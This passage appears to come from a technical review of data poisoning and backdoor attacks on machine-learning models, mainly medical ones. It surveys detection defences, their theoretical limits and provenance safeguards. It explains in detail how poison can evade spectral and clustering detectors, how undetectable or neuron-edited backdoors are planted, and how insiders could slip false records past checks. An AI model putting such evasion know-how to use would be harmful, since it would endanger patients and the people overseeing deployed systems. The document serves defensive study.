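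For example, suppose a model classifies patients as ill if their scan shows a certain mark and as healthy otherwise. Among 100 reference patients, 20 are ill, and the mark appears in 16 of them and in 8 of the 80 healthy patients, so the model makes 12 errors. The next year, the mark appears in 38% of patients. If patients with the mark are as likely to be ill as before, and so are patients without it (an assumption called covariate shift), the error rate is now about 16%. If instead the disease has become more common but affects scans in the same way as before (label shift), 40% of patients are ill and the error rate is 14%. The unlabelled scans are the same in both cases, so a method that estimates the error rate from them alone cannot be right in both.

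Leest and colleagues measured this problem on a model that predicts which subscribers will leave a music service. They simulated a real fall in listening, a database fault that replaced half of the users' activity records with zeros, and both together. They estimated the model's F1 score with three methods. The table gives the average error of each estimate.

| What changed | Assume F1 is unchanged | Assume users changed | Assume only the records changed |
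|---|---|---|---|
| Users listened less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| A fault erased activity data | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

When both changes occurred, the two specialised methods did worse than assuming that nothing had changed. Leest and colleagues propose monitoring the data pipeline to find out which change occurred, then reproducing that change on labelled data. They don't address faults in how labels are recorded, so their method doesn't cover attacks that falsify labels.

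Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2022) make a weaker assumption in *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift*. They allow the labels and a few input features to change together, as long as the remaining features keep the same relationship to them. If those remaining features differ enough between classes, unlabelled data are enough to estimate the model's performance. On real datasets, this method reduced estimation error by up to 66% compared with standard methods. But they also explain that it can't help when the inputs have not changed, because an observer who has only the inputs should then estimate that performance has not changed either, whatever has happened to the correct answers.

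### Why a poisoned model defeats these methods

A poisoning attack can create that case if the hospital's reference data come from the poisoned archive. New patients in the targeted group have the same kinds of scans as those in the archive, but their correct answers differ from the archive's false ones. If the reference data are clean and include the group, the hospital can measure the damage directly instead of estimating it.

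Methods based on confidence also share a weakness with Prati and de Faria's provisional scores, because a confident wrong answer raises the model's score. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2022), in *Confidence Matters*, found that effective backdoors tend to produce unusually high confidence. When one backdoor reached an attack success rate of 85%, the model's average confidence was 0.95 on poisoned training images and 0.92 on clean ones with the same label. If images with the trigger get similar confidence when the model is in use, they will raise its estimated accuracy. Wang and colleagues used this pattern to detect backdoors by testing whether a small patch that changes the model's most confident answers also changes its least confident ones. Their detector needs the training data as well as the model, and a hospital that buys a finished program may not have that data.

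Subpopulation attacks don't always make the model that confident. A well-calibrated model that learned from equal numbers of true and false labels would give a clear cancer in the targeted group a probability of about 50%, and a confidence threshold would mark that answer as doubtful. But in the screening example, 20 doubtful scans out of 100,000 would lower estimated accuracy by at most 0.02 percentage points. If the attacker falsified nearly all of the group's labels, the model would be confidently wrong, and even that small drop would disappear.

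The other safeguards fail for related reasons. The distance check accepts the victims' scans because they lie close to training examples, including poisoned ones. Two copies of a model trained on the same data learn the same false rule and give the same wrong answer. The variants that Nguyen and colleagues generate come from a single poisoned model, and their alarm is meant to go off only when the inputs have changed. A drift alarm compares the present with the past, but a program poisoned before its first day of use has no clean period to compare with. Triggers do change the inputs, but a few altered images a year would be hard to notice.

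Models from different suppliers are more promising because they may not share the poison. Abtahi and colleagues propose running several together and having clinicians investigate disagreements, but many disagreements would have nothing to do with an attack. The researchers report that radiologists on expert panels disagree on about 3% to 5% of cases. If two models disagreed on 3% of the 100,000 scans, clinicians would have 3,000 disagreements to review, and the attack would add at most about 8. The researchers suggest looking for groups in which disagreement suddenly increases, but this requires enough cases in each group, and a model poisoned from the start would cause no sudden increase. They describe the whole proposal as unvalidated and have not assessed its cost.

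A few true labels can correct some of these errors. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) fills in missing labels with the model's predictions, then uses a small labelled sample to estimate and remove the resulting bias. According to the paper, monitors that use no labels can guarantee a low rate of false alarms only by making assumptions about the model's calibration. The correction works for the average but is unlikely to reveal errors confined to a small group. In the screening example, a random sample of 1,000 scans would have only an 18% chance of including at least one cancer from the targeted group.

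### How long an attack might last

Abtahi and colleagues also estimated how long hospitals would take to detect poisoning. They reviewed 41 security studies and built eight scenarios, each with an estimated delay and a rating of their own confidence.

| Hypothetical target | Estimated time to detection | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Operating-room scheduling | 3–6 months | Medium |
| Program that detects pneumonia on X-rays | 6–12 months | Medium |
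| Language model that recommends medication | 6–12 months | Medium |
| Pathology model trained jointly by several hospitals | More than 1 year | Medium |
| Commercial model used by 50–200 institutions | More than 1 year | Medium |
| Intensive-care triage in a crisis | More than 1 year | Low |
| Health records written by AI scribes | More than 1 year, or never | Low |
| Organ allocation | 3–5 years | Low |

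The paper states that its estimates come from expert judgment, and none has a high confidence rating. The range of 6 to 12 months is not based on how long any hospital took to find a real attack. However, the paper's summary of results lists the delays among the "empirical findings". The paper also gives different ranges in different places, including 6 to 24 months for backdoored systems that pass standard validation.

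The reasons for the longer estimates are plausible. In the organ scenario, an insider alters 500 to 1,000 of more than 100,000 historical records so that the model favours certain transplant centres or patients. The United States performs only about 40,000 transplants a year, survival takes years to measure, and doctors can't test a suspicion by giving organs to the wrong patients. In the scribe scenario, 200 to 500 recruits visit clinics with scripted medical histories. Finding them would mean comparing records across patients, which privacy law complicates. The paper calls these legal obstacles substantial but not insurmountable.

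There is weaker support for the X-ray scenario, in which 250 to 300 poisoned images among a million could make a program miss pneumonia in one demographic group. The success rates cited for so few images are for inputs that carry a trigger. To attack a whole group without a trigger, Jagielski and colleagues used about one false example for each genuine example in the group. At that rate, 300 images might be enough only for a very small group.

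The estimate of 6 to 12 months may also be too optimistic for a disease with slow or missing labels. After six months, the targeted group in the screening example would have had about 10 cancers. Even if the hospital monitored the right group and got labels immediately, an alarm triggered by five or fewer detections would catch the attack only 62% of the time. A hospital whose labels arrive two years late could not reach that rate within a year. For a larger group with prompt labels, detection might take only weeks.

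The paper documents no real attack on a medical AI system. In an interview for Karolinska Institutet's *AI’s promise in health care comes with a hidden vulnerability* (2026), Abtahi said the researchers were not suggesting that such attacks were already happening. The few real poisoning cases that NIST lists are not medical either. The lack of documented cases is some evidence against frequent crude attacks on hospitals, but little evidence about subtle ones, which could have gone unnoticed.

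## Telling poison apart from rare but real patterns

Suppose a hospital is about to train a program on 100,000 chest X-rays. Twelve of them show a thin bright line near the edge of one lung, and all twelve are labeled with the same rare disease. No other image in the archive shows the line. Either the twelve patients really had the disease, and the program could learn a sign that few radiologists know, or somebody planted the records so that the line would work as a trigger.

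A test for coincidence doesn't help. If the archive contains 50 cases of the disease, the probability that twelve X-rays picked at random would all have that label is less than one in 10^39. The link is therefore not due to chance, but a real sign and a planted one would both produce it. Bayes' rule shows what the engineer would need:

odds of poison after seeing the records = odds before × (chance of such records if planted ÷ chance of such records if real)

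If the attacker imitates real cases well, the ratio in brackets is close to 1, and the engineer knows no more than before. A careless attacker might leave a clue, such as the same line of pixels in all twelve images. Other clues are ambiguous. If all twelve records come from one clinic, it may employ a dishonest insider or the specialist to whom doctors refer such patients.

### A trigger is a feature like any other

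Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) that every backdoor poses the same difficulty. They define a feature as any function that gives 1 for some inputs and 0 for the rest, so whether a picture contains the attacker's black square is as much a feature as whether it contains cat ears. A detector can tell the two apart only by making assumptions about natural data or the attack, and nobody has a formal description of what natural images look like.

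Two examples support the argument. In one, the researchers pasted computer-generated hats onto some of the cats in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Each altered picture was a fairly plausible photograph of a cat in a hat, still correctly labelled "cat". Models trained on the collection then tended to answer "cat" when a hat appeared in a picture of something else. In the other, the researchers left the training data unchanged, and adding a tennis ball to a photograph was enough to make an ordinary ImageNet model answer "tennis ball".

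Such accidental triggers are common. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) searched 56 models downloaded from the internet and considered free of poison, and found 315 "natural backdoors", at least one in every model. In one image model, a patch covering 0.9% of the picture changed the answer to a single chosen class for 94% of 50,000 test images. In a model that judges film reviews, adding the word "tomatoes" could flip the verdict on 90% of the test reviews. Existing scanners, designed for planted backdoors, found at most 65 of the 315. Finding a trigger in a hospital's model therefore doesn't show that anyone attacked the model.

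Tao and colleagues also require that a trigger leave a human's judgement of the input unchanged. Everyone knows that a horse wearing a hat is still a horse, so they can tell that a model that calls it a cat is wrong, whatever the cause. To apply this test to the bright line, the engineer would have to know whether patients who have it are more likely to have the disease, and the twelve records are the only evidence about that.

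### What detectors assume

Khaddaj and colleagues sort existing defences by what they assume and describe how an attacker can violate each assumption. Data from genuine patients with rare diseases can also violate these assumptions, or look exactly as a defence expects poison to look.

Many defences assume that poisoned examples form a separate group in the network's activations. An attacker who knows this can design poison that blends in. Even when the assumption is true, records from patients with a rare disease may also form a separate group, and the defence would flag them too.

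Other defences assume that a trigger is small or has a particular shape. A typical method looks for the smallest change that would make a model give the same answer for every image, and treats an unusually small change as evidence of a backdoor. A trigger as large as a hat doesn't fit this assumption. A genuine sign of disease may be decisive yet occupy only a few pixels, so a model that had correctly learned it could look as if it had a backdoor.

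A third group of defences assumes that poison never improves accuracy on clean examples. Clean-label attacks can violate this assumption. These defences may also mistake genuine records of a rare disease for poison, because such records do little for accuracy on patients with other conditions. They would improve accuracy on other patients with the same disease, but the hospital may have no more of those to test on.

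Certified defences assume that the important patterns in real data have plenty of examples. One design divides the training set into many parts, trains a separate model on each, and takes a vote among the models. Each record affects only one model, so twelve planted records can change at most twelve votes and can't overturn an answer that leads by more than 24. Twelve genuine records can't overturn it either, so a protected answer would have been the same if those patients had never been in the archive. Khaddaj and colleagues consider the assumption unrealistic for real datasets, where many useful features have only a few examples. They note that such a defence can keep competitive accuracy only if it certifies protection against a limited number of poisoned examples.

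### The strongest feature

Khaddaj and colleagues propose a different assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. Let g(k) be a model's average output on examples with a certain feature when exactly k other training examples have it. The output is high when the model clearly prefers the example's recorded label. The strength of the feature is

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k),

or how much one more example changes the model's behaviour. A backdoor has to be strong in this sense somewhere, because the model ignores the trigger when no training example contains it and obeys it once enough of them do.

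To estimate strength, the researchers trained 100,000 small networks for each of eight attacks on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. They trained most of the networks on random halves of the data. They estimated each picture's influence on the others by comparing networks trained with and without it, then searched for groups of pictures that strongly reinforced one another. They removed the most suspicious 10% of the data, or 20% for one attack, and retrained.

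This worked well against the attacks they tested. Without a defence, accuracy on pictures with the trigger ranged from 11% to 76%. With the defence, it was between 83% and 85% in all eight cases, and accuracy on clean pictures fell by at most about 3 percentage points. For one attack, which poisoned 5% of the data, the assumption failed at first. The networks were trained on half of the training set, which contained so much poison that one more poisoned example made no difference, so the measured strength was close to zero. Training them on 30% of the data solved the problem, but the researchers knew which pictures were poisoned, so they could see that the measurement had failed.

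This is risky for rare diseases. In the paper's example of a strong natural feature, one more picture of a rare dog breed quickly improves a model's accuracy on that breed, whereas one more picture containing grass does very little. A rare disease with a distinctive appearance would behave like the dog breed. Removing 10% of the data when only 1.5% is poisoned also means at least 85% of the removed examples are genuine.

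Khaddaj and colleagues reply that a natural feature stronger than the attacker's trigger would make a better trigger, so a defence has no reason to prefer removing the attacker's. This is a good argument if the aim is to stop people manipulating a model, but it is less convincing in diagnosis, where doctors may want the program to learn a feature that strongly changes its output.

Some triggers aren't especially strong. Alex, Siddiqui and colleagues (2024), in *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks*, found that networks learn some kinds of poison faster than clean images and other kinds more slowly. Their defence, BaDLoss, tracks how the error on each example changes during training and compares that curve with the curves for 250 verified clean examples. It then discards the 40% of the training data that differs most. When several attacks were present at once, BaDLoss cut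 the average attack success rate on CIFAR-10 to 8%, compared with an average of 64% for other defences.

Accuracy on clean pictures fell only slightly, even with 40% of the data gone. But if a disease affects one patient in 2,000, a random sample of 250 examples has an 88% chance of including nobody who has it. The hospital would then judge patients with the disease by how closely their curves resemble everyone else's.

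### Spectral signatures and activation clustering

Two methods from 2018 remain the usual baselines for finding poisoned examples. Both assume that poison separates from clean data in the network's activations. Tamang (2026), in *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection*, tested them on chest X-rays. To compute spectral signatures, the defender does the following for each class:

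1. Run every training image with that label through the trained network and record its activations at one layer.
2. Subtract the class average from each image's activations.
3. Find the direction in which the results vary most.
4. Score each image by its squared distance from the average along that direction. High scores are suspicious.

The score of image i is s_i = ((a_i − ā) · v)², where a_i is the image's list of activations, ā is the average of these lists across the class, and v is the direction in which they vary most.

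Activation clustering starts from the same activations:

1. Compress each image's activations to ten numbers that preserve as much of the variation as possible.
2. Divide the class into two clusters with k-means, an algorithm that assigns each image to the nearer of two centres and moves the centres until they settle.
3. Flag the smaller cluster if it contains at most 35% of the class.

The limit in the last step is Tamang's setting. A limit is needed because k-means always produces two clusters, even in a clean class. *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* points out that clustering can create apparently large differences between groups even when the population is homogeneous.

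Tamang planted a backdoor in a set of 4,708 X-rays, each reduced to 28 by 28 pixels, by adding a small white square to some images of pneumonia and relabelling them as healthy. Tamang also ran the same attack on CIFAR-10 for comparison. The table shows averages over five training runs. AUROC here measures how well the spectral scores rank poisoned images above genuine ones.

| Images | Poison in the whole training set | Poison in the attacked class | Poison found by clustering | AUROC of spectral scores |
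|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 1% | 4% | 99.6% | 0.986 |
| Chest X-rays | 5% | 16% | 99.8% | 0.940 |
| Chest X-rays | 10% | 28% | 99.5% | 0.894 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1% | 9% | 91.6% | 0.934 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 33% | 96.0% | 0.811 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 50% | 0% | 0.545 |

The X-ray results are even better than they look. Tamang ranked each class's images separately, so the unpoisoned class also contributes top-ranked images. At 10% poison, a method that ranked every poisoned image above every genuine one in the attacked class would still score only about 0.90, almost exactly the measured figure. However, the test was easy because it used a bright square in a fixed position and the attacker did not try to avoid detection.

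At the highest poisoning rate on CIFAR-10, both methods failed, although the backdoor worked on 97% of triggered images. Clustering flagged nothing. On clean CIFAR-10 data, it wrongly flagged about 3% of the training set, or roughly 1,500 images, in two of five runs. Tamang could not explain why only some runs were affected. A hospital that got such a result would have a large cluster of suspicious images even though nobody had poisoned its data.

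### When poison outnumbers the patients

Tamang's explanation for the failure of clustering is the 35% limit. If poison makes up a share p of the whole dataset and the attacked class originally made up a share q, then the poisoned share of that class is

p / (q + p).

Each CIFAR-10 class contains 10% of the pictures. Adding poison equal to 10% of the dataset to one class makes that class half poison, so both clusters may be too large to flag. Tamang didn't confirm that the clusters matched the split between poisoned and genuine pictures.

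For a rare disease, very little poison can have this effect. Suppose 50 of the 100,000 patients in the archive have the disease, so q is 0.05%, and an attacker falsely gives the same label to another 100 records, so p is 0.1%. The poisoned share of the class is 0.1 / 0.15, or 67%. If the clusters separate the genuine records from the false ones, the genuine patients form the smaller cluster, with 33% of the class. That is just under the limit, so the method would flag them as poison and keep the false records. Tamang did not test a class this rare or a poisoning rate below 1%, so this is only a prediction.

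Spectral signatures should fail in the same way. Suppose the poisoned and genuine records form two tight groups a distance d apart along the direction of greatest variation. If a share f of the class is poisoned, the class average lies f × d from the genuine group and (1 − f) × d from the poisoned one. A record's score is the square of this distance, so genuine records score f²d² and poisoned ones (1 − f)²d². At f = 1/2 the scores are equal, which may be why the method did little better than chance on CIFAR-10, a result Tamang does not explain. At f = 2/3, genuine records score four times as high as poisoned ones.

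An attacker who wants the program to miss the disease would instead label its cases as "no finding". That class may contain most of the archive, so 50 false labels would make up less than 0.1% of it. K-means would probably split such a large class by something more common, such as sex or the type of X-ray machine, and put the false records in a cluster with thousands of genuine ones. The defence may therefore miss this attack entirely, whereas it may delete real patients' records when the attacker adds false cases.

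### Methods that protect minorities also protect poison

Developers who worry about rare groups often give outliers more weight in training instead of removing them. *Like Oil and Water* (Panaitescu-Liess, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tests two such methods on training sets that also contain poison. Just Train Twice, which needs no group labels, trains a deliberately limited model, treats the examples it gets wrong as coming from neglected groups, and repeats those examples many times when training a second model. GEORGE looks for small clusters in the network's internal representation and gives them more weight.

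Both methods selected poison at least as reliably as the groups they were meant to help. Across five experiments on photographs of birds and celebrities, they selected 98% to 100% of the poisoned examples and 93% to 97% of the smallest genuine group, but no more than 12.5% of the largest groups. This is understandable, since a few pictures with false labels and a few unusual pictures with true labels are both hard to learn because most similar-looking pictures have a different label.

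Repeating poisoned examples in training could make a failed attack succeed. In a model that decides whether a celebrity has blond hair, the attacker put a trigger and a false label on 1% of the training pictures. The backdoor worked 97.7% of the time when Just Train Twice ran normally, but 0.3% of the time when the researchers used their knowledge of the attack to keep the method from repeating any poisoned pictures. The effect was smaller on the bird photographs, where repeating the poison raised the success rate of the same kind of attack from 0.5% to 20.4%.

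Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues also tested a poisoning defence called EPIc, which repeatedly deletes training examples whose effect on the model is unlike that of the others. On a tenth of the celebrity photographs, it reduced the backdoor's success rate to 0.1%, but it deleted most of the blond men, the smallest group, along with the poison. The model's lowest accuracy on any group was 40.5%, compared with 54.8% when the researchers prevented EPIc from deleting blond men. Overall accuracy was 94% in both cases.

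Sparing the minority hardly weakened the defence, and the backdoor still worked only 0.3% of the time. A developer who knows which unusual examples are genuine can therefore remove the poison and keep the minority. Without that knowledge, combining the two kinds of method did not solve the problem, because settings strict enough to stop the attack removed too much of the minority, and milder settings left enough poison for the second method to amplify.

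The paper supports these experiments with a theorem about methods that select examples by their loss, a measure of how badly the model fits each example. The theorem assumes that the attacker copies examples from the group that is easiest for the model and reverses their labels. If the model's outputs vary little enough within each group, and equally in both, then a poisoned example almost always has a higher loss than a genuine example from the minority group. Any cutoff low enough to select the minority would therefore select the poison too.

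The theorem doesn't rule out a second, higher cutoff, so that the developer deletes the examples above it and amplifies those between the two. But the developer would have to know where to set it. If the archive contained no poison, the examples with the highest loss would be genuine patients, perhaps those with the rarest disease. In the experiments with EPIc, poison and the smallest genuine group disappeared at similar rates, so the two may be harder to separate in practice than the theorem's assumptions imply.

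### Breaking the tie with verified examples

If the data alone can't distinguish poison from rare but real patterns, someone can investigate a few records and use the results to judge the rest. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) tested how few might be enough. Most earlier defences of this kind need between 100 and several thousand examples that experts have confirmed as clean. SAGE uses a smaller verified set that also includes confirmed poison.

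The method first trains a network on a separate collection of pictures so that similar pictures get similar internal representations. It then gives every unverified picture i a score between 0 and 1:

score(i) = Σ_j exp(τ × sim(i, j)) × g_j / Σ_j exp(τ × sim(i, j))

Both sums run over the verified pictures j. The value g_j is 1 if picture j is poisoned and 0 if it is clean, sim(i, j) measures how similar the two pictures are, and τ determines how much the closest matches count. SAGE deletes pictures that score at least 0.5. With 20 clean examples and 2 poisoned ones, a picture equally similar to all 22 gets a score of only 2/22, or 0.09, so SAGE deletes only pictures that resemble the poisoned examples much more closely than the clean ones.

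Han and colleagues used these numbers on CIFAR-10, with two clean pictures from each of the ten classes. Against three clean-label attacks aimed at single pictures, SAGE found on average at least 480 of the 500 poisoned examples. With SAGE, the attacks succeeded at most 5% of the time, compared with up to 100% without a defence. SAGE deleted at most 2% of the training set, though 35% to 51% of the deleted pictures were clean. EPIc deleted about 40% of the training set to defend against one of the same attacks.

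Backdoors were harder to stop. Four clean-label backdoors that had worked about 90% of the time or more still worked 13% to 46% of the time after SAGE cleaned the data. On a dataset with 200 classes, SAGE found only half of the poison, but that was enough to cut the attack's success rate from 30% to 10%.

The defender's choice of which clean examples to verify matters a great deal. When Han and colleagues chose them at random instead of taking the same number from each class, SAGE wrongly deleted about 1,500 to 2,200 clean pictures instead of a few hundred. A rare disease with no verified case is in a similar position to a class that the random choice missed. Its patients' scores depend on whichever verified examples they resemble, and if the attacker has imitated the disease, those may be the poisoned ones.

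Verifying even one of the twelve X-ray records would help. If a patient with the bright line exists and has the disease, the sign is more likely to be real. But the other eleven records could still be false, because an attacker could add false records to a real group of patients. SAGE would have difficulty with such a mixture if the real and false images were nearly identical.

Confirming that an example is poisoned can take a lot of work. Han and colleagues cite a test in which 48 professional inspectors missed more than 86% of clean-label poisons. If 1% of a training set is poisoned, a perfect inspector would have to examine about 200 randomly chosen examples to find two poisons, and one who misses 86% of poisons would have to examine about 1,400. Poisons can also get into the examples verified as clean. Han and colleagues describe a detector that relies on 100 supposedly clean images and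 does worse than random selection if just one is poisoned. They didn't test how SAGE performs if a poison gets into its clean examples, and they warn that it may do worse on medical images, which they haven't tried.

The cases most likely to need verification take the longest to verify. A hospital may wait years for new confirmed cases of a rare disease because diagnosis can take that long. Rechecking existing cases may be faster if the hospital has kept tissue or genetic results, but this covers only patients already labelled with the disease. Finding patients falsely labelled as healthy would require testing people with no recorded reason for a test. A lender can't observe whether a refused applicant would have repaid the loan, so it can check only whether someone altered the application.

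### What theory rules out

Jagielski and colleagues' theorem on subpopulation attacks covers only models whose predictions for each group are based on that group's own labels. In *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) derive a much broader limit for backdoors. In their setting, an attacker replaces part of the training data, including both images and labels, and an honest trainer then trains a model on it with a standard algorithm. The defender receives the finished model and some clean examples and must decide whether the training data contained poison. The defender's error rate is the average of the false-alarm rate and the miss rate, so guessing gives 1/2.

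In the proof, the defender also has the training data and knows the exact distribution of clean data. No hospital knows that distribution for a rare disease. The proof also requires poisoned and clean data to be very different, with a total variation distance of at least 1 − β, where β is small. This distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that have no possible record in common.

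Even so, if the number of possible records is infinite, no detector can guarantee an error rate below 1/2 against every attack. If there are M possible records, a guaranteed error rate of α requires a training set of roughly

√(β × M × ln(1/(2α)))

records or more. With β = 0.001 and α = 0.1, this is at least 100,000 records for a small table of heart-disease data. For CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training pictures, it is at least 10^3697.

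These numbers describe the worst case. Some combination of clean data and attack can defeat any given detector, but that combination may differ from one detector to the next. Pichler and colleagues demonstrate this with a detector that checks whether artificial data, viewed from one angle, have the expected distribution. An attacker who knows the angle can replace about half of 150 examples and reverse their labels without noticeably changing that distribution, but a defender who viewed the data from another angle could notice the change. If the defender knows what the attacker's data look like, detection becomes a standard statistical test, with an error rate that depends on how much poison there is and how much it differs from the clean data. Pichler and colleagues therefore accept that detection can work in specific scenarios. They also criticise researchers for rarely reporting how often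 their detectors raise alarms on clean models.

Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues (2025), in *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion, that any poisoning which works is statistically detectable, even if the attacker has unlimited computing power. Their assumptions explain part of the conflict. They consider only attacks that achieve their purpose, and they assume a data source that was clean at some earlier time. In general, they guarantee only that their test does better than guessing, which may be too little for a hospital deciding whether to delete records. Their practical results on standard image collections, however, were close to those of the best existing detector. The assumption of an earlier clean source is also difficult for rare diseases, because if the twelve patients arrived after the clean period, their records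 would differ from the earlier data whether they were real or planted.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) considers a dishonest trainer instead of a dishonest data contributor. In its example, a bank pays an outside firm to train a model for approving loans. The firm returns an accurate model but keeps a secret key that lets it tell any customer how to change a few insignificant digits of an application so that the model approves it.

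One way to build a backdoor works for any model and uses digital signatures, which are cryptographic codes that prove who sent a message. The backdoor responds only to inputs that contain a valid signature, which nobody can forge without the key. If the bank can only submit inputs and observe the answers, it can't feasibly find even one input on which the backdoored model differs from the original. Even if the bank saw some of the firm's altered applications, it couldn't produce a new one.

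A second construction remains hidden even if the bank can inspect the model's internal numbers and all of the training data. The firm runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers the algorithm starts from. To tell the tampered numbers from genuine ones, the bank would have to solve a problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible. Goldwasser and colleagues proved this for two simple types of model, one of them a network with a single hidden layer, and left open whether the result extends to other popular training methods.

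Neither construction helps an attacker who can only add records to an archive. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that backdoors planted through data poisoning probably can't be hidden as well, because spectral methods can find traces of them. The results matter mainly to a hospital or bank that buys a finished model.

Goldwasser and colleagues also discuss ways to disable a backdoor without finding it. A purchaser could supply the random numbers used in training and demand a cryptographic proof that the firm ran the agreed algorithm with them. This works when the firm provides only computing power, but is much harder when the purchaser also depends on its expertise. Further training by the purchaser isn't reliable, because the signature backdoor can survive it. Adding random noise to every input can disable a backdoor if the purchaser knows how much the attacker changes an input. An attacker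 who expects the noise can make larger changes, and noise strong enough to stop those may make the model useless for honest customers.

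## Provenance: knowing where data and models came from

Provenance is a record of where data or a model came from and who changed it. It is attractive in these fields because checking it requires no ground truth. A hospital or bank that lacks the right answer for a case can still check who supplied the data and whether anyone has altered it since.

### Signing and logging the data

Raff, Benaroch and Farris propose a simple version in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023), which is to put a digital signature on every pair of data and label:

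1. When a radiologist labels an X-ray, software computes a hash of the image and label together. A hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters even one pixel or letter.
2. The software signs the hash with a secret key that belongs to the radiologist.
3. Before training, the developer recomputes the hash and checks it against the signature. If the image or the label has changed, the check fails.

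The signature has to cover the image and its label together. If the two had separate signatures, an intruder could swap the labels of a healthy patient and an ill one, and all the signatures would still be valid.

Signed pairs expose an intruder who changes stored images or labels. They don't expose someone who alters an image before the radiologist labels it, as in a clean-label attack, or a radiologist who deliberately gives false labels. Raff and colleagues reply that these attackers can affect only new data, so the developer can go back to an earlier, clean state. They add that having several people label each image makes a dishonest labeller easier to notice. This argument is weaker where honest experts often disagree, as the eight pathologists did on nearly half of the skin lesions.

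Signatures on single records also don't reveal deletions. An attacker could remove half of the patients with a rare disease, and every remaining signature would be valid. An append-only log solves this by including in each entry the hash of the previous one, so nobody can remove or change an old entry without changing all the later hashes. Someone outside the hospital must keep a copy of a recent hash, or an administrator could rewrite the whole log. The log would help against an insider who edits old transplant records, because it would show hundreds of changes to outcomes doctors had recorded years before, but it wouldn't detect entries that were false from the start.

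A versioned dataset adds a hash of the entire collection for each training run. *Poison Forensics* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2022) describes an attacker who breaks into the server after the developer has screened the data for poison but before training begins. If the developer trains only on the version that passed the screening, a mismatched hash will reveal any later change. It won't reveal poison that got through the screening, because that poison is part of the approved version.

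### Signed models and proofs of training

A hospital that downloads a model can check the developer's signature on the file to detect tampering in transit, because even a small edit changes the file's hash. Such tampering may take very little effort. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes adding a backdoor to a capable agent by editing fewer than ten neurons. According to Pogorelec (2026), in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, the method requires no retraining, and the agent then runs the attacker's command when a trigger appears.

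Backdoored models behave normally under almost all conditions, according to Microsoft's *detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), so testing a model is a poor substitute for checking its signature. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) warns that public model libraries such as Hugging Face can distribute backdoored models.

A signature offers no protection if the developer poisoned the model before signing it, or if an attacker has taken over the developer's account. Such a takeover has already happened with ordinary software. NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case* reports that on June 1, 2026, attackers hijacked publishing credentials and released malicious versions of 32 packages in a public software library. The packages carried integrity signatures, which are supposed to show that software came through the proper process.

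A buyer can guard against a dishonest developer by asking for proof that the model was trained on the stated data. The developer commits to a dataset by publishing its hash, records the order of the examples and the random numbers used, and saves a copy of the model at regular intervals. An auditor then picks some of these intervals, repeats the training from one saved copy to the next, and compares the results. The auditor needs access to the data, which a hospital's supplier may be unable to give.

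How well this works depends on how much of the training the auditor repeats. Suppose training has 100 intervals and the auditor repeats ten at random. If the developer poisoned 20 of the 100, the auditor has a 90% chance of repeating at least one poisoned interval, but if the developer poisoned only one, the chance is 10%. The auditor should therefore always repeat the last interval, where a developer could edit the finished model. Different chips also round numbers slightly differently, so the auditor must accept small discrepancies, and a small enough edit could pass as one of them. The cryptographic proof that Goldwasser and colleagues suggest would avoid the sampling problem.

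None of this stops an attacker who poisoned the data before an honest developer used it. The proof would then correctly show that the developer trained the model on the poisoned dataset.

For a language model, the records also have to cover pretraining. In experiments by Hu and colleagues, the backdoor survived tuning on clean data, so a hospital with perfect records of the tuning stage would have found nothing wrong. The attack had some success even when poison made up 0.0005% of the pretraining text, or about 500,000 of 100 billion tokens. A developer who collected that text from the open web can record each page's address and the date, but often doesn't know who wrote the page.

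### An insider with valid credentials

Provenance can show where a record came from, but not whether it is true. Suppose a radiology technician adds 250 false X-rays to an archive of a million, much as in one of the scenarios by Abtahi and colleagues. The technician's signature is valid, the log shows the uploads at the right times, the dataset's hash covers the false images, and the supplier can prove that it trained the model on exactly that dataset. Every check succeeds because the technician really did supply the images.

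More detailed provenance would limit what the technician could do. If the scanner signed each image, for example, the technician couldn't fake X-rays but could still attach a false label to a real one.

Knowing who supplied each record is useful even when nobody knows which records are false. It lets a project limit each person's influence. If the project accepts at most 50 X-rays from any one person, the technician needs four accomplices to submit 250 false images. Provenance also strengthens the defence in which models trained on separate parts of the data vote. If the developer divides the records at random, 250 false images from one hospital could affect up to 250 votes, but they affect only one if the developer keeps each hospital's records together. However, a specialist hospital that treats nearly all the patients with a rare disease then also gets only one vote.

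Another use of provenance is to compare contributors. Suppose 10% of X-rays of young patients are labelled as pneumonia, and the technician's 250 false images show young patients who have pneumonia but are labelled "no finding". If the technician uploads no other X-rays of young patients, the chance that 250 honest ones would include no pneumonia label is less than one in 200 billion. But if the technician also uploads 1,000 genuine X-rays of young patients, the share labelled as pneumonia falls only from 10% to 8%. About one honest technician in 100 would have a share that low by chance, and differences between clinics' patients would make it more common. The comparison is therefore much less likely to catch an insider who mixes the false images with many genuine ones of similar patients.

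Provenance also speeds up cleanup after poisoning. Once a hospital has reason to distrust the technician, it can find and remove every X-ray that person supplied and identify each model trained on any of them. Without provenance records, it would have to treat a million X-rays as suspect. Removing everything the technician supplied also discards genuine X-rays, which matters if they include rare cases.

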